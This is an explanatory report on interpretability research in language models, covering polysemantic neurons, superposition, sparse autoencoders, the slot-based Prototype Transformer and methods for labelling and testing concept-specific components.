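# Concept-Specific Components in Language Models: Finding Them, Ablating Them and Testing Whether They Recur

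## What a concept-specific component is

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Its designers fix the overall plan but don't decide what each part will do. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, often billions of them, to improve its predictions. In the process, some parts become *concept-specific components*, which respond mainly to one *concept*. A concept is a category that a person can name and illustrate with words or sentences, such as "female", "New Zealand" or "COVID-19". A component can be anything in the network that a researcher can remove separately, from a single neuron to one of the storage channels in the Prototype Transformer, which Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Prototype Transformer*. Researchers look for concept-specific components because they hope to inspect how a model works and to change one behaviour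 without disturbing the others.

### From a sentence to a probability

Take the sentence "The girls are here." A model first splits it into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Assume that each word is one token, and ignore the full stop. The probability of the whole sentence is then a product of predictions, each of which uses only the words to its left:

P(The girls are here) = P(The) × P(girls | The) × P(are | The girls) × P(here | The girls are)

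The standard architecture for computing these factors is the transformer. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the model replaces each token with a list of numbers (a vector) and passes it through a stack of *layers*. A layer does not overwrite the vector. It computes an update and adds it, so that every position in the sentence has a running sum, known as the *residual stream*. If r is the residual stream after layer i, then

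r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) comes from the layer's attention heads and m(i) from its neurons.

An *attention head* moves information between positions. For the current token, it computes weights over that token and all earlier ones, uses them to sum the tokens' linearly transformed vectors, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. When the model predicts the word after "are", a head at that position can put most of its weight on "girls" and so add the information that the subject is plural and female.

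A *neuron* works within one position. It multiplies the vector there by its input weights, adds up the products and applies a nonlinear function to the total, typically one that flattens negative values towards zero. The result, called the neuron's activation, determines how much of a fixed output vector the neuron adds to the residual stream. Some papers use "neuron" for any coordinate of any vector in the network. This report follows Ferrando and colleagues in using it only for the value after the nonlinear function.

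At the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The *softmax* function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. For example, if the vocabulary contained only "are", "is" and "her", and their scores after "The girls" were 3, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 84%, 11% and 4%. Because heads and neurons all add to the residual stream, a researcher can delete one contribution and let the rest of the network run, which is called *ablation*. The deletion also changes what later layers receive, so its total effect can be larger or smaller than the effect of removing that term from the final sum alone.

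*Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts a text. *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0*, a set of course notes, gives the standard formula, in which M is the number of words and the text is one that played no part in training:

perplexity = 2^(−(1/M) × Σ log₂ p)

Suppose a model gives the four words of the example probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4. The average of the base-2 logarithms is −2 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing each time among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. Because perplexity is an average over all the words in a text, it is not very sensitive to changes that affect only one concept. In a text of 1,000 words, halving the probability of a single word raises perplexity by about 0.07%. A component could therefore have a large effect on the probability of the word "women" and barely change the perplexity of a whole document.

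Training starts from random weights and usually presents the text in random order. The *random seed* is the number the computer uses to generate these random choices. Training with a different seed but the same data and design produces a second model of the same kind with different initial weights.

### Why a concept need not have its own component

Nothing in this architecture requires the model to represent "female" with a single neuron. Later layers work with weighted sums of many values, so they can use a combination of neurons as easily as a single one. Ferrando and colleagues point out that the nonlinear function, which acts on each neuron separately, encourages concepts to line up with individual neurons, but it does not guarantee that they will.

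Suppose instead that a layer has two neurons, A and B, and that "female" raises both by one, while "plural" raises A by one and lowers B by one. Each neuron's value is measured relative to its resting level, so it can be negative.

| Word | Female | Plural | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| girl | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| boys | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| girls | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

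A later layer can recover both concepts exactly, because (A + B)/2 gives "female" and (A − B)/2 gives "plural", but neither neuron represents either concept by itself. Both neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, and the code for "female" is *distributed*, meaning it is spread across more than one neuron.

Ablation gives confusing results in such a layer. Setting A to zero turns "girls" into (0, 0), the code for "boy", which removes both concepts. Setting B to zero leaves "girls" unchanged, although B holds half of the code for "female". It does change "girl" and "boys", which both become (1, 0) and can no longer be told apart. An experimenter who ablated B only on the word "girls" would wrongly conclude that B had nothing to do with gender.

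Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same construction, apart from a change of scale, in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. They start with two features on two separate neurons and rotate the code by 45 degrees. The two feature directions remain at right angles, so the neurons are polysemantic because of the coordinates rather than a lack of dimensions.

A shortage of dimensions is a separate and better-known cause. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions, a condition known as *superposition*. If "royal" is added to the two-neuron layer, the three directions can no longer all be at right angles. Shi and colleagues consider three directions at 120 degrees to one another. If only one concept is present, with strength 1, a readout along its direction gives 1 and the other two readouts give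 −½. Clipping negative values to zero then recovers the concept perfectly. If two concepts are present, as in "girls", each reads out at half strength. If all three are present, as in "queens", they cancel out, and the layer is in the same state as if none were. The arrangement therefore works well only for concepts that rarely occur together.

Studying a single neuron is enough to show that it is polysemantic, but explaining why is much harder. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes one neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) stresses that superposition, one proposed explanation, is a property of the whole layer. Demonstrating it conclusively means identifying more features than there are neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of the competing explanations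 contributes to polysemantic neurons in trained models.

*Sparse autoencoders* are a common attempt to get round the problem. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It converts an activation vector h into a longer list of numbers z, and then tries to rebuild h from that list:

z = σ(Uh + b),  ĥ = Dz + c

Here σ is a nonlinear function, and training sets the matrices U and D and the offsets b and c. Training pushes the reconstruction ĥ to be accurate and most entries of z to be zero, so a few active units have to account for each activation. Each unit's column of D is a direction in the original space, called a *sparse autoencoder feature*. In the two-neuron layer, a successful autoencoder would have one unit for the "female" direction, (1, 1), and another for the "plural" direction, (1, −1).

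The researcher chooses how many units an autoencoder has, so that number is not a count of the concepts in the model. Shi and colleagues mention an autoencoder with 34 million units, of which only about 12 million were ever active, for Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. They also cite Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who found that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A feature with a persuasive label may therefore reflect the model less than it appears to.

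Ordinary neurons can also be useful units of explanation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied sentence openings such as "The parents", after which a model should prefer "are" to "is". They found that about 200 neurons were enough to account for this preference in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The model kept almost all of its preference for the correct verb when every other neuron was held at its average value, and lost almost all of it when those 200 were held at their averages instead. This supports explaining grammatical number in this model by a small group of neurons, rather than by a single "plural" neuron or by the whole network equally.

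### Responding, being needed and recurring

Someone who calls a neuron a "female neuron" may be making any of three claims. The first is that the neuron *responds* to the concept, meaning that it is more active on female words than on others. The size of that difference is its selectivity. The second is that the model *depends* on the neuron, meaning that predictions involving the concept get worse when a researcher ablates it. The third is that the neuron *recurs*, meaning that a model trained with a new random seed develops a counterpart. Each claim can be true while the other two are false, as some invented cases show.

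A neuron can respond to the concept "female" without affecting the model's output or recurring when the model is retrained. Suppose one neuron is far more active on "girls", "queen" and "actress" than on the matching male words. No later layer gives its output any weight, so ablating it doesn't change the probability of "her". The researchers then retrain the model from four new seeds and find no similar neuron.

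Suppose an attention head carries forward the most recent noun, whatever it is. The head is as active after "table" as after "girl", so it isn't selective for "female". Ablating it still cuts the probability of "her" after "The girl lost" from 40% to 10%, because the choice of pronoun depends on the noun. In the retrained models, several heads carry the noun forward, and ablating any one of them has no such effect. The original model therefore depends on the head to predict a female word, even though the head isn't selective for the concept and doesn't recur.

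When a component recurs across retrained models but fails the other tests, it has usually been mislabeled. Suppose a researcher reads ten sentences that strongly activate a unit, notices that they all begin with "She", and names the unit "female". Every retrained model contains a unit with the same pattern of activity. But on held-out sentences, which played no part in choosing the unit, it activates on the first word of any sentence, "He" as much as "She", and ablating it doesn't change the probability of any female word.

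In real networks too, a component's response to a concept doesn't show how much the model depends on that component. Shi and colleagues describe a neuron that detects French text in a model with 70 million parameters, the numbers that training sets. Ablating it raised the model's prediction error by 8%, but ablating a French-text neuron in a model with 6.9 billion parameters raised the error by only 0.2%. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested vision transformers, which process images, on counting objects. In the final layer, a simple classifier could read the count from the vectors at the objects' positions, yet swapping in vectors from another image did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, the swap changed the answer, although the classifier recovered little about the count. This experiment used images and whole vectors, so it isn't direct evidence about gender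 neurons, but it does show that neither kind of evidence can substitute for the other.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw a similar conclusion from the history of neuroscience. They distinguish between the information a network represents, the information its computation uses, and what stays constant across implementations, such as models trained from different seeds. They also caution that a unit's selectivity has proved a poor guide to its importance for a task.

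Testing for recurrence also requires deciding what should reappear. In the two-neuron layer, training from a second seed might produce a code in which "female" is (1, −1) and "plural" is (1, 1). Neuron B's response to gender would then be reversed, although the two neurons together would still represent both concepts. Paulo and Belrose (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that changing only the seed leads autoencoders to learn different sets of features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that many of the features that fail to reappear still reflect a reproducible low-dimensional structure, which each autoencoder divides differently. Failing to find a component again is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent.

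### The meaning of "slot"

Researchers use "slot" in several senses. In Slot Attention (Locatello et al., 2020), slots are vectors that compete for parts of an input, and the network refines them over repeated steps. In *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026), slots are sets of directions inside the vector at a single token. Given "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", the tokens about Bob carry Bob's trait in a "current-entity" slot and Alice's in a "prior-entity" slot. In tests on Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, a classifier could read traits from the prior-entity slot, but the model did not use that slot to answer direct questions, such as which character is tall.

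From here on, *slot* means one of a fixed number of separate channels through which a layer stores and retrieves information about earlier text. Yordanov and colleagues use the word in this sense when they call their prototypes "representational slots". Such a slot belongs to the layer and gathers information from many tokens, whereas Bogdan and Lindsey's slots are directions within the vector at one token.

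## How the Prototype Transformer sends text through slots

The Prototype Transformer, which Yordanov and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, replaces the attention heads in Meta's LLaMA-3 design with a fixed number of slots in each layer. It keeps the residual stream and the neurons. Information can pass from one token to a later one only through a slot. Every slot has a *prototype*, a learned vector that determines how much each token puts into the slot and how much each later token takes out.

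Attention heads compare each token with every earlier one, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length. The Prototype Transformer compares each token only with the prototypes, so the work grows in proportion to the length. However, the model cannot look back at an individual earlier word, because each slot holds only a single running average of the earlier text.

### Writing, averaging and reading

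Suppose a layer has R slots. Let x(j) be the vector at position j when it enters this part of the layer, and let P(k) be the prototype of slot k. Their match score is the dot product x(j)·P(k): multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the products. The *write gate* turns a token's R match scores into weights with a softmax:

w(j,k) = exp(x(j)·P(k) / τw) / Σₗ exp(x(j)·P(l) / τw)

Here l runs over all R slots, and τw is a learned number called the temperature. A higher temperature makes the weights more even. Each token's weights across the slots add up to 1. The write gate therefore divides each token among the slots, unlike an attention head, which divides its weight among the positions in the text.

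Each slot then averages what it has received from earlier positions:

M(i,k) = [Σ β(k)^(i−j) × w(j,k) × V x(j)] / [Σ β(k)^(i−j) × w(j,k)], summing over all j < i

The learned matrix V extracts the content to store from x(j), as a vector half as wide. Each slot k has its own learned decay β(k), a number between 0 and 1. A token's contribution shrinks by this factor with each step further back in the text. Dividing by the sum of the coefficients turns the total into a weighted average, so a slot that has received very little still returns a vector of normal size.

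The *read gate* has the same form as the write gate, but it uses the current token, a second temperature τr and another learned matrix, W:

q(i,k) = exp(W x(i)·P(k) / τr) / Σₗ exp(W x(i)·P(l) / τr)

y(i) = U × Σₖ q(i,k) × M(i,k)

The learned matrix U converts the combined slot contents back to full width, giving y(i). The layer multiplies y(i) by a learned number α and adds the result to the residual stream, which the layer's neurons then process as usual. Yordanov and colleagues start α at 1 and track it during training. They take a quick fall in a layer's α as strong evidence that its slots contribute little to the prediction.

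Both gates use the same prototype, but W allows the tokens that read from a slot to differ from the tokens that write to it. The sums include only earlier tokens (j < i), so a slot, unlike an attention head, can't return the current token. That token affects only the read weights and otherwise passes through the residual stream.

The model doesn't have to recompute these sums for every new token. If N(i,k) is the top half of the fraction, then

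N(i,k) = β(k) × [N(i−1,k) + w(i−1,k) × V x(i−1)]

and the bottom half follows the same rule without V x(i−1). Each slot therefore needs to store only one vector and one number, however long the text is.

### A two-slot example

Suppose a layer has two slots, A and B, and processes the fragment "girls football club" at a temperature of 1. If "girls" has a match score of 2 with A's prototype and 0 with B's, its write weights are e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88, for slot A and about 0.12 for slot B. If "football" has scores of 0 and 2, its weights are reversed. At a temperature of 2, the weights would be closer together, at about 0.73 and 0.27.

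In this example, both slots have a decay of 0.95. When the model reaches "club", "girls" is two steps back and "football" is one step back. In slot A, "girls" has a coefficient of 0.95² × 0.88, or about 0.79, and "football" has 0.95 × 0.12, or about 0.11. After normalisation, slot A is about 88% "girls" and 12% "football", and slot B is about 11% "girls" and 89% "football".

Now suppose "club" scores 2 against A's prototype and 0 against B's at the read gate. The model takes 88% of its result from slot A and 12% from slot B, which gives a mixture of about 78% "girls" and 22% "football". The matrix U converts this mixture into an update to the vector for "club".

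The decay also gives each slot a *half-life*, the number of tokens after which a contribution's coefficient has fallen by half:

half-life = −ln 2 / ln β(k)

For a decay of 0.95, this is about 13.5 tokens.

### The argument that slots specialise

Yordanov and colleagues argue that averaging pushes each slot towards one kind of content. A slot that takes in tokens with unrelated meanings can return only a mixture of them. Suppose one prediction depends on whether the text is about girls, and a later one on whether it is set in New Zealand. If both pieces of information are in the same slot, no choice of read weights can retrieve one without the other. With two slots, a later token can read only the one it needs. Training should therefore favour prototypes that keep the two apart, because this improves predictions.

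It also helps that the slots compete for each token, since a larger write weight for one means less for the rest, and that slots in the same layer don't exchange contents before the read gate combines them. Yordanov and colleagues contrast this lack of exchange with the Perceiver, an earlier architecture that also compresses its input into a fixed set of vectors but lets those vectors attend to one another.

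The equations imply a further reason for slots to be selective, which is that normalisation can let a selective slot retain a word for much longer than its half-life suggests. Suppose "girls" enters a slot with a weight of 0.88 and the next 26 tokens enter with a weight of 0.01 each. At the position after those tokens, two half-lives have passed and the coefficient for "girls" has fallen to a quarter of its original value. The word still makes up about 61% of the slot's content, because little else has entered. If the slot had taken an equal 1/32 share of every token, "girls" would make up less than 2%.

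These pressures don't guarantee one concept per slot, partly because averaging doesn't erase everything it mixes. If "female" and "New Zealand" lie along separate directions in the stored vector, the average of one purely female token and one purely New Zealand token has half the original strength along each direction, and a later layer can still detect both. The average loses which token had which property, and often which came first. The pressures therefore favor separating contents that would interfere with each other's use, and these may not match the categories that people have names for.

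There are also far more concepts than slots. The model's vocabulary has 16,000 tokens, so a layer that divided them evenly among 32 slots would send 500 to each. The model can't discard tokens that fit no slot, because each token's write weights must add up to 1. Yordanov and colleagues didn't choose 32 by counting concepts. In tests on a smaller model, going from 32 to 64 slots per layer lowered perplexity only from 94.0 to 93.5, while speed fell from 89 to 60 iterations per second.

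In the first layer, averaging and competition alone did not spread the text across the slots. The researchers trained several variants of a six-layer model from a single seed, and in the plainest one a single first-layer slot took 37% of the weight. Three changes cut the corresponding share to 8% and lowered perplexity from 149.9 to 133.3. They used the same weights for reading and writing in that layer, and they raised the starting temperature from 1.0 to 3.0. (They call 3.0 the "sharper" setting, but their equation divides by the temperature, so a higher value makes the weights more even.) The third change, which mattered most, was to blend each token's content with that of the previous four tokens before writing it to the slots in the first two layers. When they left out only this blending, perplexity rose to 145.7.

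The trained model offers some support for the argument. Its write weights concentrate on fewer slots in deeper layers, while the attention heads of a comparable transformer show no clear trend. The comparison is loose because it uses write weights for one model and the sizes of the vectors that attention heads handle for the other. A slot can also receive a large share of the weight and still be polysemantic.

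A more direct test would remove the averaging and check whether the slots become less specific. Yordanov and colleagues came closest to this when they removed the normalisation, but they reported only how the change affected speed and perplexity, which rose from 94.5 to 97.7. A language model that rated the slots found a clear theme in most of them, though Yordanov and colleagues acknowledge that some slots remain polysemantic and that the labels are approximate.

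### The trained model

For their main interpretability experiments, Yordanov and colleagues used a model with 12 layers of 32 slots each, 384 in all. Its residual stream is 512 numbers wide, and it handles 512 tokens at a time. They trained it on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational quality. Their sample had about 250 million tokens in 360,000 documents, and they used about 339,000 of those documents for training.

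They trained three other models on the same text for comparison. The one they call LLaMA is a standard transformer with the LLaMA-3 design, not one of Meta's released models. Mamba and DeltaNet are existing alternatives to standard attention whose computation, like the Prototype Transformer's, grows in proportion to the length of the text. The last two columns of the table below come from smaller models with 6 layers and a width of 256, trained on about 18,000 documents.

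| Model | Perplexity, large model | Small model, 1,024 tokens | Small model, 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 25.8 | 62.7 | 61.9 |
| Mamba | 26.5 | 69.3 | 67.8 |
| Prototype Transformer | 29.5 | 80.7 | 83.0 |
| DeltaNet | 31.5 | 68.1 | 67.5 |

The Prototype Transformer's perplexity of 29.5 is about 14% higher than LLaMA's. This means the typical probability it gives to the correct next token (the geometric mean) is 3.4%, compared with 3.9% for LLaMA. The perplexity gap was 15% for the smaller models at their default length of 256 tokens, so it did not grow with scale over this range. Yordanov and colleagues point out that the LLaMA design has gone through several versions and theirs is a first attempt.

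Other tests gave a similar ranking, with one exception. On GLUE, a set of nine English language-understanding tasks, the Prototype Transformer averaged 67.6 after further training on each task, against 71.6 for LLaMA, 68.6 for Mamba and 64.5 for DeltaNet. The exception was a comparison on 100 prompts, in which Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google, judged which of two continuations was better. Mamba ranked first in that test, and the Prototype Transformer did better than LLaMA.

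The model's clearest weakness is long text. When the text length increased from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, the other three small models improved slightly and the Prototype Transformer got worse. Yordanov and colleagues suspected a bottleneck, since everything a token receives from earlier text has to pass through 32 averages. To widen it, they tried doubling the number of slots, the number of layers, and the width of the vectors. At 2,048 tokens, these changes reduced perplexity from 83.0 to 76.1, 71.8, and 70.2, respectively.

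Wider vectors helped most, which suggests that slots carry a good deal of varied information. If each slot held just one concept, we might expect adding slots to help more than widening them. This evidence is only suggestive, because doubling the width also enlarges the residual stream and the neurons.

In a speed test, the Prototype Transformer overtook LLaMA only at about 32,000 tokens, and at 131,000 tokens it was roughly three times as fast. DeltaNet was faster than both at these lengths. The perplexity tests stopped at 2,048 tokens, where the small Prototype Transformer was already falling behind, so they don't establish whether it would make good use of 32,000 tokens or more.

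### Half-lives and local patterns

Each slot learns its own decay, so its half-life roughly indicates the distance over which it works. The middle half of the slots have half-lives between 7.8 and 13.4 tokens, short compared with the 512 tokens the model can handle. Some half-lives are far shorter. One slot in layer 8 (counting from 0) has a half-life of 0.14 tokens, so a token's contribution shrinks to less than 1% of its previous size with each further step back. Unless the write weights differ enormously, such a slot holds little more than the previous token.

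Yordanov and colleagues expected slots with short half-lives to respond to local word patterns, such as punctuation and common function words. To test this, they collected the tokens that activated each slot most strongly and measured how repetitive they were:

repetition = 1 − (number of different tokens / total number of tokens)

For example, one slot in layer 2 responds to phrases such as "in the" and "of the", and has a half-life of about 5 tokens and a repetition score of 0.73. Another slot in that layer responds to expressions of change, such as "converted to", and has a half-life of about 12 tokens and a repetition score of 0.25.

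Across all the slots, the relationship is much weaker. The rank correlation between half-life and repetition is −0.22, where −1 would mean that repetition always fell as half-life rose. When Yordanov and colleagues divided the slots into four groups, from the shortest half-lives to the longest, the average repetition scores were 0.41, 0.34, 0.40 and 0.27. Most of the difference comes from the group with the longest half-lives. Repetition is also an indirect measure of locality, since a slot that responded only to the name of one country would have a high repetition score however far its information had to travel. A slot's half-life is a hint about its role and can't replace examining the text that activates it.

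### Reading before writing

A slot's read gate tends to peak one token before its write gate. Yordanov and colleagues give the example of a text that begins "which type of fall protection systems are right for your", where the read weight of one slot in layer 4 peaks at "fall" and its write weight peaks at "protection". They found the same one-token lead consistently in the texts that most strongly activated the slots they examined.

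This timing suits a model that predicts the next token. At "fall", the model has to predict what follows, so information related to "protection" is useful there. Once "protection" has appeared, the write gate can store it for later. Yordanov and colleagues call this pattern "predict and consolidate", and suggest that the ban on reading the current token encourages it.

In this example, the read gate retrieves an average of the earlier words, weighted by how well they matched the slot's prototype. It can't retrieve "protection", which hasn't occurred yet. The pattern is therefore evidence of when the model reads from a slot, but doesn't establish that the retrieved content improves the prediction. A slot also has two profiles of activity, one for each gate. Someone who looked only at the read gate might label this slot with words that come before "protection", rather than with "protection"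 itself, as the write gate's activity would indicate.

### Concepts that designers specify in advance

Yordanov and colleagues trained their model only to predict text, and then had to look for the slots that responded to "female" or "COVID-19". The alternative is to choose some concepts before training and teach the model to represent them in known places.

In *Steerling-8B*, the company Guide Labs (2026) claims that users can trace any token generated by its model of that name to the input text, to concepts a human can understand and to the model's training data. It also claims that users can suppress or amplify particular concepts without retraining the model. The company says it trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens, about 5,400 times the size of Yordanov and colleagues' whole sample, and that the model's performance is "within range" of models trained on two to seven times more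 data.

A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, gives an outsider's reading of how the model works. It describes a diffusion model, which produces text by refining many tokens over repeated steps, with a sparse autoencoder between the last layer and the output scores. An extra term in the training objective appears to push the autoencoder's units to match labelled concepts. The author objects, while inviting correction, that such training could make the model look interpretable without giving the labelled concepts any causal effect on its decisions. For instance, a labelled unit could respond to female words without the model using it to choose between "her" and "his". Guide Labs claims that users can change the output in predictable ways by adjusting a labelled unit. If so, that would count against the objection, but settling the matter would require tests on each concept.

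A model trained on concepts specified in advance can still learn others. In *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs says it found thousands of concepts that it had never explicitly trained the model to learn, including British spelling, typographical errors and a single concept for "you" across six languages. Guide Labs had to work out from the model's activity what each one represented, as Yordanov and colleagues did with their 384 slots.

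## How a component is matched to a concept

Some researchers start with a component, such as one slot, and look for a concept that describes it. This can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for, but the label depends on someone's judgement. Others start with a concept, such as "female", and search the network for components that correspond to it. This approach uses a fixed definition, but the search always ranks some component first, even if none matches the concept well.

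### Reading the text that activates a component most

The simplest method needs only a trained model and a large collection of text. The researcher runs the text through the model, sorts the sentences by how strongly they activate the component, reads the top ten or so, and labels the component with whatever they have in common. Yordanov and colleagues did this for slots by summing each slot's write weights over each passage and ranking the passages by the total.

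The label can depend on which collection of text the researcher uses, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They studied single coordinates of the vector that BERT, a language model from Google, produces for a whole sentence. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated coordinate 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, the top sentences opened with a date and described an event. Among sentences from novels, the top ones described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

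To see how common this was, two annotators looked for shared patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a coordinate, but in only 14% of the random sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets that lay furthest along a random direction, which there was no reason to expect BERT to use. Each coordinate had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

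Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion largely to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close to one another and share a topic. The researchers recommend testing every label on several datasets.

Labels for sparse autoencoder features can fail in a similar way. *SAEExplainer* (2026) checks a label by generating new text that fits it and measuring whether the feature activates. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, described one feature as responding to web development instructions, but text written to that description didn't activate it. The feature responded to a much narrower subject, the programming language Dart. Another feature's existing label was third-person singular verbs, but the feature responded to the word "Hates" in film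 titles. The paper uses both cases to promote its new labelling method, so they don't show how often labels fail.

### The Prototype Transformer's labelling test

For each slot, Yordanov and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 the ten passages that activated the slot most, along with the tokens in each passage that had the highest write weights. The model had to name the main theme, count the passages that contained it, and count the unrelated themes, up to ten. It then combined the two counts into a score from 1 to 10 for how clearly one theme stood out. The instructions define 3–4 as very weak hints of a pattern, 5–6 as a moderate theme and 7–8 as a strong one.

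They applied the same procedure to the attention heads of their LLaMA model and to two selections of sparse autoencoder features from that model. As a baseline, they had GPT-5.1 score 384 sets of ten random passages. In the table, the figure after each ± is the standard deviation of the scores.

| What GPT-5.1 scored | Number | Clarity of main theme | Passages with main theme | Unrelated themes |
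|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slots | 384 | 6.52 ± 1.93 | 7.88 ± 2.25 | 3.86 ± 1.94 |
| Autoencoder features, highest variance | 384 | 5.91 ± 1.92 | 7.86 ± 1.84 | 4.33 ± 1.82 |
| Autoencoder features, most often active | 384 | 5.52 ± 1.81 | 7.47 ± 1.88 | 4.68 ± 1.82 |
| Attention heads | 48 | 5.02 ± 1.28 | 6.69 ± 1.84 | 5.02 ± 1.55 |
| Random passages | 384 | 3.20 ± 1.02 | 4.03 ± 1.78 | 6.97 ± 1.28 |

The slots scored highest on every measure, but their lead over the high-variance features is small. The main theme appears in nearly the same number of passages for both. The slots lead by 0.61 points on clarity, where the spread within each group is about 1.9. If the clarity scores followed a bell curve, a random slot would score higher than a random high-variance feature about 59% of the time.

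The comparison with attention heads favours the slots because they divide the work more finely. LLaMA has only four heads in each of its 12 layers, so each head handles a much larger share of the work than one of 32 slots. This difference alone could raise the slots' score, regardless of how they work.

The test also accepts themes other than concepts like "female". GPT-5.1 is instructed to count punctuation as a theme and to treat a clear pattern in the most active tokens as sufficient evidence of one. One slot in layer 0 responded to negative contractions such as "don't" in all ten passages, and one in layer 9 scored 9 for dates and historical periods. The labels for lower-scoring slots are vague. A slot in layer 1 scored 6 for risks and problems, a theme that GPT-5.1 stretched to cover drought, drug addiction and the wiring of semiconductors. A slot in layer 5 scored 4 for educational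 or explanatory writing, which describes most of the FineWeb-Edu collection.

*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses stricter instructions for judging autoencoder features. They tell the judging model to base its decision on the tokens where activation peaks, to give no credit for a label that describes only the topic of the whole sentence, and to be skeptical of vague labels. The last two slots would probably fail under these instructions.

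### What the baseline rules out

The random passages provide a baseline for the clarity scores. GPT-5.1 found a main theme in about four out of ten unrelated passages and rated its clarity at 3.2, so a score of 3.2 does not show that a component has a theme. The slots average 3.3 points higher, so the passages that activate a slot have more in common than passages drawn at random.

The baseline doesn't show that the slots' themes came from training. In the BERT study, randomly chosen sentences rarely shared a pattern, but random directions produced patterns as often as BERT's own coordinates did. Automatic labels have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and in many settings the features scored about as well as those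 from trained transformers. *SAEBench* (2025) found only slightly higher labelling scores for a trained model than for a random one.

The equivalent check here would be to score the slots of an untrained Prototype Transformer, which might do quite well. In the first layer, a slot's write weight depends almost entirely on the current word, so even a random prototype would favour the same few words throughout the collection, and GPT-5.1 would count a recurring word as a theme. A slot in layer 9 that responds to many different ways of writing a date is harder to explain this way.

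The choice of autoencoder features raises a separate question. Each autoencoder had 4,096 features per layer, and Yordanov and colleagues scored only the 32 with the highest variance or the 32 that were active most often. They describe this as deliberately favouring the autoencoder, since they scored every slot, good or bad. But both rules tend to select broad features. Choosing by frequency does so by definition. For variance, suppose a feature has strength s on a fraction p of tokens and is zero elsewhere:

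variance = p × (1 − p) × s²

A feature with strength 1 on 20% of tokens has a variance of 0.16. A "New Zealand" feature with strength 5 on one token in 1,000 has a variance of 0.025, and would need a strength of almost 13 to exceed the first feature's variance. Selecting by variance can therefore miss a feature that is rare, strong and specific.

The results fit this explanation, since the features selected by frequency scored lower than those selected by variance. The selection probably put the autoencoder at a disadvantage, although a frequent feature can still have a clear theme, such as commas. Even so, frequent features are in one sense the fairer match for slots, which are also broad because the 32 in each layer have to divide every token among them. Each selection left 99% of the features unscored, so the test can't establish that slots are clearer than autoencoder features in general.

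GPT-5.1 was also given no passages in which the slot was inactive. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a more demanding test. One language model writes a description of a feature from up to ten of its strongest examples and five from each quarter of its range of activations. A second model receives the description and excerpts from different articles, and predicts which excerpts activate the feature. In the harder version, the inactive excerpts activate a similar feature. For example, if a slot responded to women and its label was "people", the label might pass when the inactive excerpts were about bridges but fail when they were about men. The study tests the 100 features whose removal does the most damage and 100 random ones, rather than selecting features by frequency or variance.

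### Comparing concept text with other text

A researcher who starts from a concept can measure a component's selectivity directly by collecting sentences that contain the concept and comparable sentences that don't, then calculating how well the component's activation separates them. One measure is the difference between the two average activations, divided by the spread within each group. If a neuron averages 2.0 on sentences about women and 0.5 on sentences about men, with a spread of 0.75 in both groups, its selectivity is 2. Another measure is the probability that a random concept sentence activates the component more than a random sentence from the other group, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The neuron above would score about 0.92 if its activations followed a bell curve in each group.

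Both measures depend on the comparison sentences. A neuron that responds to people in general will separate "She is a nurse" from "The bridge is long" but not from "He is a nurse". The researcher also needs held-out sentences and has to allow for chance matches, which turn up in any search through thousands of components.

Testing on equal numbers of concept and comparison sentences can also make a component look more specific than it is when the concept is rare. A component that activates on 90% of sentences about New Zealand and 1% of all others will do very well in such a test. But if one sentence in 1,000 is about New Zealand, only about 8% of the sentences that activate the component will be about New Zealand.

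Attention heads produce vectors rather than single numbers, so Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, score them by direction. They first represent the concept as a vector v, for example by taking a difference between averages:

v = (average of r over concept texts) − (average of r over other texts)

Here r is the residual stream, typically at the last token in the final layer. They can also use the direction of a sparse autoencoder feature. They then run the concept texts through the model and score each head:

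score = average over concept texts of cos(a, v)

In this formula, a is the vector the head adds to the residual stream. The cosine is 1 if a points the same way as v, and 0 if the two are at right angles. The highest-scoring heads become the concept's "module".

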